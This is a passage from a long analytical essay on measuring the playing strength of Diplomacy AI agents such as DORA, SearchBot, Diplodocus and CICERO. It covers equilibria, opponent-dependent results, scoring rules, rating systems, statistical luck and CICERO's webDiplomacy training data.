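These are equal when p = 4/7, and A then loses 1/7 per round on average whatever B does. B can hold A to that result by playing b₁ with probability 5/7. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two mixtures form an equilibrium.

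The argument works for every two-player zero-sum game. In an equilibrium, B can't gain by switching strategies, and since B's gains are A's losses, A can't do worse than the equilibrium result, whatever B plays. The example is slightly unfair to A, but if the players swap seats and play again, the two results cancel out. In a game balanced this way, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to anyone, so "strongest" has a clear meaning. A game may have several equilibria, but they all give the same result, so it doesn't matter which one an agent finds in self-play.

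However, a strategy that nobody can beat doesn't always win the most against weak players. If B foolishly plays b₂ every time, A's careful mixture still loses 1/7 per round, while a₁ would win 2.

### What changes with a third player

Suppose only Austria, Italy and Turkey are left in a game, all equally strong, and each must support one of the other two. If two of them support each other, they eliminate the other one and score half each. If no two support each other, nobody makes progress and each scores a third.

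| Austria supports | Italy supports | Turkey supports | Austria's score | Italy's score | Turkey's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Austria | Either | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Turkey | Either | Austria | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Either | Turkey | Italy | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Italy | Turkey | Austria | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Turkey | Austria | Italy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Each of the three possible alliances is an equilibrium. If Austria and Italy support each other, neither gains by leaving, because an alliance with Turkey would give it at most the same 50%. Turkey can't gain by changing its order either, because it scores nothing whatever it does. Turkey therefore plays an equilibrium strategy and loses every game. No other strategy would help, because the other two can always ally with each other. An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so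 it doesn't protect Turkey from two players working together.

Whether Turkey does better by supporting Austria or Italy also has no single answer, because it depends on which equilibrium the other players expect. If Austria supports Turkey and Italy supports Austria, Turkey scores 50% by supporting Austria and 33.3% by supporting Italy. If Italy supports Turkey and Austria supports Italy, the scores are reversed. Game theorists call the problem of arriving at the same equilibrium "equilibrium selection".

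Diplomacy players can also fail to coordinate on individual orders. A support order counts only if it exactly matches the supported unit's order, so two allies who agree on a target can still fail because each orders support for the other's attack and neither attacks.

Having many players doesn't cause this problem by itself. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, self-play without human data was enough for superhuman results in multiplayer poker, possibly because poker offers few chances to cooperate. In their 2022 no-press paper, Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to language. A program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not learn English, so its skill would be useless with an English speaker.

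### DORA against one opponent and against six

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tested both situations in 2021 with DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a typical turn, far too many to compare, so DORA uses a neural network to propose a few dozen and computes an approximate equilibrium among them. It then makes small changes to the good ones to find better orders that it would otherwise miss. In one game, a version of the agent playing France rated its army as safe because it had overlooked the only two Austrian replies, out of more than four million, that would dislodge it. Human players found both replies quickly.

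The team first tested DORA in the two-player game, France against Austria. Five top webDiplomacy players, ranked between 1st and 29th on the site in this variant, accepted invitations to play. They could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the 26 official games. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which wins only about a third of the time between equally skilled players.

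The team also adjusted for luck in DORA's own random choices. In the earlier example, suppose A mixes a₁ and a₂ in a ratio of 60 to 40 and B plays b₂. A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so if A picks a₁ and wins 2, the whole 2 is luck. Removing such luck lowered DORA's overall average from 87% to 78%, still well above 50%.

DORA was nonetheless far from an equilibrium. A program the team trained solely to beat it won 90.5% of the time. The paper points out that exploiting one fixed opponent is much easier than playing without weaknesses. Even so, "superhuman" here means better than five strong human players, and a better strategy exists.

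For the seven-player game, the team trained another DORA from scratch. They seated one copy of it among six copies of another agent, then one copy of that agent among six DORAs. The other agents included DipNet, the imitation agent that Paquette and colleagues built in 2019; SearchBot, which starts from human play and improves on it by calculation; and an agent that learned first from human games and then from self-play.

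| Agent X | Agent Y | One X among six Ys | One Y among six Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

If each agent had a single playing strength, the stronger of two should score above an equal share (14.3%) when it plays alone against six copies of the weaker, and the weaker should score below that share when the roles are reversed. The first three pairs fit this pattern. In the last three, whichever agent is alone does badly.

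The two DORAs are the clearest case, because they differed only in the random numbers used in training. Neither can be much stronger than the other, yet each scores about half an equal share or less when it plays against copies of the other. The result with SearchBot is less certain, because 11.0% is only about two standard errors below an equal share.

The seven-player DORA learned to play well in games made up mostly of DORAs, even though training needed more compute than for the two-player game and the team used a smaller network. Six DORAs held a lone SearchBot to 1.1% of the total score. Being in the majority doesn't explain this result, since six DipNets let the same SearchBot take almost half.

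More self-play could make an agent worse against human-like opponents. Against six SearchBots, the human-started agent scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. The team thought this happened because the agent's play drifted away from human habits. They got their best results by stopping training early.

### The Diplodocus tournament

All the human-like opponents in those seven-player tests were programs. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues tested a retrained DORA against people in the 200-game tournament. Two piKL-based agents, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, came out ahead. Diplodocus-High stayed closer to human play during training. The fourth program, BRBot, had learned the best replies to a model that imitates people.

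Each game had one agent and six human players, with no messages and five minutes per turn. Each agent played 50 games. The 62 participants, from beginners to experts, came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. They knew that every game contained an AI but not which player it was. The team paid them by the hour, because a prize for winning might have tempted friends to collude. Games ended at random, with a 20% chance each year from 1909 and a 40% chance from 1913, so nobody could plan a last-minute grab for centres. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

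The team rated players with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and which of the seven powers each player was assigned. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games.

| Participant | Rank | Rating | Average score (± one standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
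| Highest-rated person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

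The people in DORA's games averaged 14.5%, so it did about as well as a typical opponent, though most of the regular participants had higher ratings. Some of what it learned from self-play evidently carried over. But the same approach had beaten some of the best players in the world at the two-player variant, while DORA ranked 32nd in games against six people.

Three expert players also judged the agents from the tournament games. Each expert received seven games by each agent, one for every power, and was not told which agent was which.

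| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is strongest? | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| How strong is Diplodocus-Low? | Exceptional | Very weak | Very strong |
| How well does Diplodocus-High cooperate? | Low | Very strong | Good |
| How strong is DORA? | Not great | Very weak | Poor |

The experts all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed sharply about which version. No two experts saw the same games, so we can't tell whether their standards differed or one of them happened to see Diplodocus-Low's worst games.

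The experts agreed about DORA, and much of their criticism was about how it dealt with people. One expert noticed that it seemed to misjudge what humans would do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it kept expecting Russia not to attack. The others thought it picked too many fights and gave potential allies little useful support. They also criticised its tactics, so unfamiliar conventions don't fully explain its poor result.

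### SearchBot against strangers and against champions

SearchBot, described in 2020 in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, was the first of these agents to play people. It predicts what people would do, then computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn, assuming everyone plays like a typical human on later turns.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57, for an average score of 26.6%, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site. However, the rank covers several versions of the agent, because most games took one or two months and the team fixed bugs and updated the model while they were running. The team then combined the results from several accounts.

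SearchBot's main weakness was that it failed to form coalitions. When one player was about to win unless the others worked together, it sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. The team found that in some of these positions, none of the orders SearchBot had considered could have prevented the loss.

The team also tested whether skilled people could learn to exploit SearchBot by playing it repeatedly. They invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play alone against six copies of the same program. The two played 35 games against each of three programs, five as each power.

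| Six identical opponents | Experts' average score |
|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% |
| SearchBot's model of human play, without the search | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

The bots clearly became harder to beat. The experts played SearchBot last with each power, so practice should have helped them, but their results still fell. They averaged 40% in their five games against SearchBot as France and scored nothing in the other 30, which gives the overall average of 5.7%.

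This doesn't show that SearchBot was a better player than two champions, because copies of SearchBot play unusually well together. The team found that several copies arrived at compatible strategies when they calculated separately. A person facing six of them is in the same position as a lone DORA among SearchBots. The result would probably be quite different for one SearchBot among six champions. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark also measures how well a newcomer does against one particular group of opponents, six copies of Devstral-Small.

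*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* concludes that expert humans can't exploit SearchBot. These games are consistent with that conclusion, but a machine might be able to exploit it. SearchBot was too slow to train against, so the team trained a program to exploit a faster, weaker imitation of it. That program scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation. The real SearchBot is almost certainly harder to exploit, but we don't know by how much.

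### When the better agent depends on the opponents

In the same study, which of two agents ranked higher depended on their opponents. The team built another agent that picks the best orders on the assumption that everyone else plays like the model of human play. It scored 69.3% against six copies of that model, where SearchBot scored 52.7%, and 67.3% against six DipNets, where SearchBot scored 51.1%. But one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six of the new agents, while one new agent scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots. An agent that relies on its opponents' typical mistakes scores more against players who make them but does worse when they don't.

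The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports a reversal more directly related to alliances. The CICERO team compared two value models. They trained one on the assumption that other players might coordinate their orders, as people do when they can talk in private, and the other on the assumption that everyone acts independently.

The value of a position depends on whether opponents are assumed to coordinate. Suppose two neighbours can take either of a player's two centres, but only if both attack the same one. If they coordinate, the player is sure to lose a centre. If each picks a target at random, the player loses a centre only half the time.

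| Value model | Average score against six coordinating imitation agents | Average score among independent search agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expects coordination (used in CICERO) | 55% | 22% |
| Expects independence | 47% | 26% |

The standard errors are about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap, though the four-point gap is less certain. The team concludes that each model does better when the group matches its assumptions. That is plausible, but coordination was not the only difference between the groups. The coordinating opponents imitated people, while the independent ones searched for good orders. Testing the same opponents with and without coordination would show whether coordination alone reverses the ranking.

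CICERO's team had a good reason to choose the model that expects coordination, because they were building an agent for games with private messages. If they had picked the winner of a tournament among independent search agents, they would have chosen the other model.

### What a claim about strength has to name

Playing strength in Diplomacy has to be stated relative to specific opponents, because SearchBot's average score ranges from almost nothing to more than two thirds across tests from 2020 onward.

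| SearchBot's opponents | Average score |
|---|---|
| Six copies of Albert, a hand-written program | 69.3% |
| Six copies of DipNet | 51.1% |
| People on webDiplomacy | 26.6% |
| A mixed field of eight other agents | 7% |
| Six copies of DORA | 1.1% |
| Six copies of the human-started agent | 0.5% |

Any player scores less against better opponents, so a table like this would look much the same if strength were a single quantity. Only the reversals show that strength is not a single quantity. In either case, 26.6% means little unless we know who was playing.

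It also has to name the scoring rule. Most of SearchBot's games on webDiplomacy used draw-size scoring, in which all the survivors of a draw share the points equally. Sum-of-squares scoring would have given it 30.9% for the same games instead of 26.6%. The difference can be much larger for other players. In the earlier scoring example, the leader got 42.0% and the player with two centres got 1.7% under sum of squares, but draw-size scoring would give each of them 16.7%. A cautious player who always survives may therefore look excellent under draw-size scoring but poor under sum of squares.

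Playing strength also depends on whether players can talk. One of the experts who judged Diplodocus-High found that it put little effort into cooperation. The expert remarked that many great no-press players do the same, but that this would not work once players could talk. The CICERO team's simulations support this. Against six agents that imitated people and sent messages, Diplodocus-High, the highest-rated participant in the no-press tournament, scored 11.3%, which is below an equal share of about 14.3%. CICERO scored 32.0% against the same kind of opponents.

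Others can therefore test the claim that SearchBot averaged 26.6% in 116 no-press games against people on webDiplomacy, mostly under draw-size scoring. They would have to guess most of these details if the claim were only that SearchBot plays at human level.

### Agents that do well in most company

One could reply that this argument gives too much weight to unusual cases. Good players tend to be good in most groups, and an agent that beats every group it has been tested against is strong in any sense that matters. The best evidence for this comes from the four agents in the 2022 tournament, which Bakhtin and colleagues had also tested in a mixed field of programs.

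| Agent | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Apart from the two versions of Diplodocus, which are practically tied in both columns, the order is the same. The games among programs alone would have predicted the tournament results quite well. The comparison of value models also gives some support. Both self-play models beat a model trained only on human games by a clear margin among the search agents, and at least matched it against the coordinating agents. Self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits therefore helped or did no harm in both groups, though which version did better depended on the opponents.

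But the fields in which Diplodocus did well were all made up of humans or programs that played somewhat like them. The programs in the mixed field had all learned from human games, and Bakhtin and colleagues chose them to represent a range of human-like play. The evidence supports a general playing strength among opponents who share roughly human conventions and can't talk, which is narrower than strength against all opponents. The result is still useful because people are the opponents most researchers care about.

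The human-started agent shows how such a record can mislead. It scored 45.6% among six DipNets and 36.3% among six SearchBots, but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Anyone who had tested it only against agents trained on human games would have called it strong against every group tried. Seating one Diplodocus among six DORAs would be a much harder test of the reply than another field of human-like programs, and it would need no human players.

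## Whether scores and ratings measure skill

If a game stops with the players on 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 0 and 0 centres, sum-of-squares scoring gives the leader about six times as much as the player with four centres, while draw-size scoring gives them the same. So even against the same opponents, a player's score depends on how the organisers divide the credit. Ratings also depend on that choice because they are calculated from scores. Luck also matters more than most accounts of CICERO's games suggest.

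### One final position under four rules

| Centres | Sum of squares | Draw size | Rank points | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.4% | 20% | 28.6% | 31.1 |
| 8 | 25.2% | 20% | 23.8% | 22.3 |
| 7 | 19.3% | 20% | 19.0% | 18.5 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 20% | 14.3% | 12.2 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20% | 9.5% | 9.6 |
| 0 (each) | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0.1 per year played |

Rank points give six points for first place, five for second, and so on down to zero for last, with ties split equally. The table shows each player's share of the 21 points. The mixed rule comes from *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*, a page on The Diplomatic Pouch, a website for Diplomacy players. It gives each survivor a score proportional to S² + 4S + 16, where S is the player's number of centres. Survivors with few centres get a larger share than they would under S² alone.

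Tournaments that score by place often reward first place much more than sum-of-squares scoring does. *Tournament Scoring* (2020) describes such systems as centre counts with bonus points added. The Diplomatic Pouch's *C-Diplo* gives an example from one European system, in which the leader gets 50 points with 11 centres and an ally who finishes with ten gets 25. Under sum of squares, the ally would get 83% of the leader's score.

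### When betrayal pays

Just before the game stops, the player with eight centres may have several ways to improve their result. The table shows how many percentage points each would add to their score.

| What the player with eight centres does | Sum of squares | Draw size | Rank points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one centre from the player with seven | +6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes two centres from the leader, an ally | +14.2 | 0 | +4.8 |
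| Joins the leader in eliminating the player with four, for two centres each | +6.2 | +5.0 | 0 |
| Helps the two smallest survivors take one centre each from the leader | +1.7 | 0 | +2.4 |

Sum-of-squares scoring rewards players for gaining centres, no matter who loses them. Draw-size scoring gives nothing for growth short of a solo win, but it rewards players for surviving and for eliminating others. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* notes that players can improve their score from a draw by eliminating anyone they don't need. Draw-size scoring therefore gives players a reason to attack a weak ally, while under sum of squares the more tempting target is a strong ally with an open border.

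Rank scoring rewards attacks that change the players' order. *C-Diplo* argues that an experienced player under that system need not stab a novice ally, because finishing one centre ahead is enough. That centre may still have to come from the ally, but the player has little reason to take four.

The rules differ most when a solo is possible. Suppose two allies can share a game for 50 points each, and one considers attacking the other to win outright. If a solo is worth 100 and the loser gets nothing, the attack pays only if it succeeds more than half the time. Diplomacy World's *Proposed DipCon Scoring System*, a sketch for a Diplomacy convention, would still give 48 points to an attacker who lost the race but reached 16 centres. If p is the chance of success, the attack then pays when

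100p + 48(1 − p) > 50

which works out to p > 4%. The players and the position are the same, but a reckless attack has become a sensible one. A count of betrayals therefore partly reflects the scoring rule.

Players also disagree about how to reward those who stop a leader. In The Diplomatic Pouch's *Scoring Draws*, a player describes a game in which several powers held a line together against France. Italy finished with six centres and Russia with two, but the writer doesn't think Italy did three times better, since either could have thrown the game to France. Sum-of-squares scoring would have given Italy nine times as many points as Russia. The writer proposes dividing credit among alliances instead.

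Another article on The Diplomatic Pouch defends scoring only the final position. It accepts that this encourages everyone to attack the leader, but argues that a good player times their rise so that they can stay on top. Both views are reasonable, but they describe different skills.

Rescoring finished games under a different rule doesn't fully solve the problem. SearchBot's average on webDiplomacy rises if every game is rescored by sum of squares, the rule it was trained for, but its human opponents were mostly playing for a share of a draw and might have made different moves under sum of squares.

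### CICERO's percentage and a benchmark's points

CICERO's average score of 25.8% is a share of a fixed total, while Duffy and colleagues' benchmark adds up years survived, final centres and a bonus for an early win. If our example game stopped in 1925, the benchmark's formula would give the five survivors 35, 33, 32, 30 and 29 points, so the leader would score only 1.2 times as much as the smallest survivor.

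No formula converts one kind of score into the other. In the benchmark, a player can score 41 points in a single game by surviving to 1925 with 16 centres. Under sum of squares, that result scores 83% if the six rivals hold three centres each, but only 47% if one rival has 17. An average over 20 games loses even more detail, because a few early wins can offset weak finishes.

o3's 41.2 points in that benchmark therefore don't show that it played better than CICERO, which scored 25.8%. If researchers published the final centre counts of benchmark games, anyone could calculate a sum-of-squares score. The two scores would then be in the same units, but the opponents and game lengths would still differ.

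### Stretching Elo to seven players

A plain average also ignores who the opponents were. Ratings try to correct for this. In the chess system devised by Arpad Elo, the expected result of player A against player B is

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A player rated 100 points higher than their opponent should score 64%. After the game, the system changes each rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. If the full adjustment is 32 points, the favourite gains 11.5 for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

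One way to use Elo in Diplomacy is to break each game into 21 two-player results, one for every pair. Another is to compare each player's share of the credit with an expected share. A system described on The Diplomatic Pouch calculates a strength of e^(R/500) for each player and divides it by the total for the table. The update is then

new rating = old rating + V × (result − expected result)

where V sets how fast ratings move. Here is one update with V set at 100, using a set of ratings from that site and our final position.

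| Rating | Centres | Expected share | Change under sum of squares | Change under draw size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8 | 30.5% | −5.3 | −10.5 |
| 1200 | 7 | 16.7% | +2.6 | +3.3 |
| 1100 | 0 | 13.7% | −13.7 | −13.7 |
| 1000 | 10 | 11.2% | +28.2 | +8.8 |
| 1000 | 5 | 11.2% | −1.4 | +8.8 |
| 900 | 4 | 9.2% | −2.9 | +10.8 |
| 800 | 0 | 7.5% | −7.5 | −7.5 |

The leader was expected to get 11.2% and got 39.4%, so their rating rises from 1000 to 1000 + 100 × (0.394 − 0.112), or about 1028. The favourite loses rating points despite finishing second. The player with four centres loses rating points under sum of squares but gains more than anyone else under draw-size scoring, so the ratings still depend on the scoring rule.

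### webDiplomacy's GhostRatings

webDiplomacy ranks its players with GhostRatings, which follow the same idea. Their inventor's explanation, *How exactly does it work?*, gives the same update formula and credits Elo as the only inspiration. The seven players' results in a game always add up to one.

Yonni (2018), in *EIDRaS Ratings*, a forum discussion, gives a more intuitive description: everyone bids a fraction of their rating, and the bids form a pot. If f is that fraction, R the player's rating and T the total for the table, the player pays fR and receives their share of a pot worth fT. The change in their rating is

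fT × result − fR = fT × (result − R/T)

This is the same Elo-style update, with an expected result of R/T. A stronger table increases the pot but doesn't change a player's own bid.

In *Ghost Rating Formula* (2023), another thread on the site, a player with a rating of 100 asks about a three-way draw at a table whose ratings total 1,050. They calculated that they would lose 14.28 points, but they should gain points. If everyone bids a fraction f of their rating, the player puts in 100f and takes out a third of 1,050f, or 350f, for a gain of 250f. With a bid of 5%, that is 12.5 points. Someone replied that the site's published formula probably contained an error. If so, even the ranked players could not check their ratings from the official description.

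### What one number leaves out

A rating treats skill as a position on a line, so if A is above B and B is above C, A must be even further above C. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give the standard counterexample of rock, paper and scissors, each of which beats one of the others. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts an even chance in every match, although the winner of every match is certain.

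Elo can also be inaccurate when the players have a clear order of strength. In another of their examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If we add copies of B until there are ten, the many close results against B dominate the calculation, and Elo gives A only about a 63% chance of beating C. A league that enters many versions of one language model could distort its ratings in this way.

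In Diplomacy, which player is better can also depend on who else is playing, as already seen among the no-press agents. webDiplomacy divides GhostRatings into seven categories, including one each for full-press, gunboat and live games and three for two-player games. Separate ratings can show that someone is good at tactics but poor at negotiation, though the full-press rating still combines the two skills.

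### Treating each game as a vote

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each game as a vote that ranks its seven players by their final number of centres. A voting rule then combines the votes into one ranking, so scores from different games don't need to be in the same units. The disadvantage is that a narrow lead counts the same as a solo victory.

The choice of voting rule matters. In one of their examples, three competitors take part in five events:

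- A finishes ahead of B, with C last, in one event;
- A finishes ahead of C, with B last, in one event;
- C finishes ahead of A, with B last, in two events;
- B finishes ahead of C, with A last, in one event.

C finished ahead of each rival in three of the five events, so Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a competitor beats head to head, puts C first. The Borda count, which works like the rank points above, gives A and C six points each, because A finished ahead of B four times. Elo also rates A and C equally.

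To test the approach on Diplomacy, the researchers used 31,049 games played on webDiplomacy between 2008 and 2019, with 52,958 players. They ranked the players using about 28,000 of the games, then counted how many of the 21 pairs of players in each of the other 3,000 games finished in a different order from the ranking. They repeated this with 50 random splits. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors. Approval voting, which here gives a point to each player who finishes in the top two or three, also did significantly better than Elo, but Borda did significantly worse than Elo.

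This is good evidence that Elo is not the best available predictor of who will finish ahead. It is weaker evidence that the rules that beat it measure skill, because the average player had only about four games in the data. The 52,958 players could form 1.4 billion pairs, but the games contain only about 650,000 pairwise results, so almost none of the possible pairs ever met. Copeland's rule treats two players who never met as tied. A regular who finished ahead of 60 people and behind 40 therefore ranks above a newcomer who beat all six opponents in their only game.

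Regulars may well be better players, in which case rewarding attendance improves the predictions. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that unequal numbers of games can affect their results and say they made no adjustment because Elo makes none. But attendance can't be the whole explanation, since Borda also rewards it. Lanctot and colleagues recommend a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which handles both cycles and near-copies, but they don't report a Diplomacy result for it.

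### How much of a score is luck

None of these methods helps much if there are too few games. Meta's team did not publish a margin of error for CICERO's 25.8%, but we can estimate one from their simulations. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, CICERO averaged 32.0% ± 1.7% in 280 games against six imitation agents, 40 as each power. The supplement doesn't define the margin. If it is one standard error, the typical spread of a single game's score around the average is

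1.7 × √280 ≈ 28 percentage points

and the standard error over 40 games is 28/√40, or about 4.5 points.

This estimate comes from games between programs, so it could be wrong for games with people, but other results suggest it is about right. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% over 50 games with people, with a stated standard error of 4 points, which again gives a spread of about 28 points. The same calculation gives 34 for SearchBot's 116 games, probably because many of them ended in a solo. In the simulations, a version of CICERO with a weaker value model averaged 25.8%, the same as CICERO's score in the league. Its spread was 25 points, which would reduce the error over 40 games to 4.0 points.

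CICERO's average score was 25.8%, with a standard error of 4.5 points, which gives a 95% range of about 17% to 35%. An average player would score 25.8% or higher less than one time in a hundred, so luck is a poor explanation for CICERO's success. The one regular player who did better led CICERO by nine points but played only 11 games. The standard error of that lead is also about nine points, so we can't tell which of the two was stronger.

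The estimate also raises the number of games needed for the missing experiment on CICERO's messages. The earlier figure of 45 games per version, enough to detect a fall from 26% to 14%, assumed a spread of 20 points. In the simulations, agents averaging near 26% had a spread of 25 points, and those averaging near 14% had a spread of 20. With these spreads, researchers would need about 56 games per version.

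Chance affects average scores more in a benchmark of only 20 games. If the benchmark used sum-of-squares scores with a standard deviation of 28 points, each model's average would have a standard error of 6.3 points, and two models would have to differ by almost 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The all-model benchmark reports much smaller margins, such as 3.1 points for o3. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation of single-game scores is about seven points.

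But a smaller spread doesn't make the benchmark more precise if the differences between models shrink too. The benchmark's top six models are within 3.1 points of one another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap between two models, researchers would need about 190 games with each.

### Seats, newcomers and chosen opponents

Some powers are easier to play than others, so a player's score depends partly on which power they draw. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* lists average human sum-of-squares scores on webDiplomacy that range from 11.0% for Austria to 18.2% for Turkey. Someone who always played Turkey would therefore look almost four percentage points better than they are. But if players draw their powers at random, these differences account for less than 1% of the variation in scores between single games. Weighting all seven powers equally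 changed SearchBot's average score only from 26.6% to 26.9%.

The best seat also depends on the scoring rule. In the games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Russia won outright 6.6% of the time and England 4.6%, but Russia was defeated 39.8% of the time and England 29.1%. A rule that mainly rewards outright wins therefore favours Russia, while one that rewards survival favours England. The all-model benchmark tests every model as France, so it doesn't show whether a model could survive as Austria.

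Unequal numbers of games distort a ranking more. In CICERO's league, 37 of the 83 players, counting CICERO, played only one game. If those 37 were all equally good and scores in single games had a spread of 20 percentage points, we would expect the luckiest to score around 50%. The best of them scored 49%, so luck alone could have put that player at the top of the list. Adding up points instead of averaging them favors players who enter more events. Graepel and Herbrich (2006), who developed the TrueSkill rating system at Microsoft, make this point and note that cumulative points also ignore the strength of the opposition.

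Rating systems can give newcomers' games less weight. EIDRaS, which calculates expected scores as shares of a table's total (The Diplomatic Pouch, *EIDRaS Explained*), does this. Some very new players had been getting very high ratings, so Yonni reduced the rating swings for anyone with seven games or fewer. A reply in *EIDRaS Ratings* (2018) questioned the cut-off, citing a player near the top of the GhostRatings list who had won eight games outright, none of which was much evidence of their skill.

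Players on an open site can choose which games to join, so a good record may reflect weak opponents. A rating corrects for this only if the opponents' ratings are accurate. In a pot system, points only move between the players in a game. Friends who play only one another will therefore keep the same average rating however much they improve, and the best player in a weak group can have the same rating as the best in a strong one. The groups need to play each other before their ratings can be compared. webDiplomacy accordingly describes GhostRatings as an approximation of a player's skill relative to others on its site.

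## Whether a result on one website's players holds for other people

Like a GhostRating, CICERO's average score of 25.8% compares it only with the players on one website. Meta's team trained CICERO on games from webDiplomacy and then entered it in a league there, so the score may partly reflect how well its play suited that site's players.

### What CICERO learned from

The team obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 40,408 of them included messages, 12.9 million in total. Before handing over the data, the site anonymized the accounts and ran a program to redact personal information. To check the program, people redacted 100 games by hand, and it had caught everything they redacted.

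Along with each training message, the dialogue model received labels describing the game and the writer. The game labels gave the turn length, the scoring system, and whether players were anonymous and could see one another's votes for a draw. With these labels, the model could learn that people write differently in a five-minute turn than in a day-long one. The writer label rated the player from 1 to 5, with 5 for roughly the top fifth of players. In its own games, CICERO always wrote with this rating set to 5 so that it would imitate the better players.

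The team supplemented the site's games with sample messages from the experts because the agent's opening messages varied in style and quality. They may have varied because nobody had selected the training games for good writing. In one of the experts' samples, Austria tells Turkey that an alliance between the two is "extremely underrated" and offers help in taking a centre.

On the first turn, the team multiplied λ by ten to keep CICERO's orders especially close to human habits. λ controls how closely the planner follows the imitation model's predictions. CICERO then played about the same range of openings as people do, and predicted the same range for its opponents.

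In the league, however, CICERO negotiated with people who talked far more than the typical player it had learned from. The training games averaged about 320 messages, so if each message went to one player, the average player sent or received about 91. In the league, CICERO sent and received 292 per game.

### Memorised games, local habits and familiar opponents

The objection is that CICERO had learned the openings, conventions and tone of the community that then tested it. That objection could mean several things, and the team disclosed more about some than others.

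Memorising old games would not have helped CICERO for long, because every game starts from the same position but the choices of seven players usually lead somewhere new after a few turns. The team also held back 20,563 messages from training and measured how well the model predicted them. With the board and the intended orders as input, its perplexity was 7.7, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words or word fragments at each step. The model had therefore done more than memorise old messages, but the held-back messages also came from webDiplomacy, so the test didn't measure how well it would predict messages written elsewhere.

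*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* doesn't report how often CICERO copied a training message word for word, and outsiders would struggle to find out. The paper's supplement restricts the messages to its authors and rules out a public release, although Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reported that the team would make its data accessible to other researchers. The older collection by Paquette and colleagues has orders from 105,266 games with private messages, but not the messages, and researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement to use it.

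CICERO learned habits shared by the players in its training data. The clearest example is its choice of pronouns, which has nothing to do with strategy. The team searched the training messages for "he", "she", "they" and their other forms, and found that 75% of the matches were masculine and 1% feminine. CICERO likewise overused "he" for players whose gender it had no information about.

It is harder to judge how many of CICERO's habits were specific to the site. In a test game, CICERO suggested that Italy could "always lepanto". Diplomacy players well beyond webDiplomacy use that name for an Italian attack on Turkey. The fashion for attacking France from the start, which a player described on the site's forum in 2019, may have been more specific to webDiplomacy. A researcher could use the orders that Paquette and colleagues collected to compare openings on webDiplomacy with those on another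 site, but not to compare how players talked.

Some of CICERO's 82 opponents had probably written messages that it trained on, since the games and the training data both came from webDiplomacy. The team doesn't say how many. The site anonymized the accounts, so it would be in the best position to count them.

This overlap matters less than it may seem to, because the dialogue model's inputs include the writer's rating and the current game but nothing that identifies an account. CICERO could not look up how a particular opponent had treated allies in the past. The overlap would matter mainly because those people shared the habits CICERO had learned.

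### Human players learn from their community too

CICERO's opponents had the same advantage, since the league's regulars had learned from playing one another. Nobody thinks less of a strong club player for knowing how the other members like to open. The team also wanted CICERO to fit in, because earlier agents that had learned without human data had done poorly with human allies. The advantage therefore doesn't undermine the claim that CICERO played as well as good players in this league.

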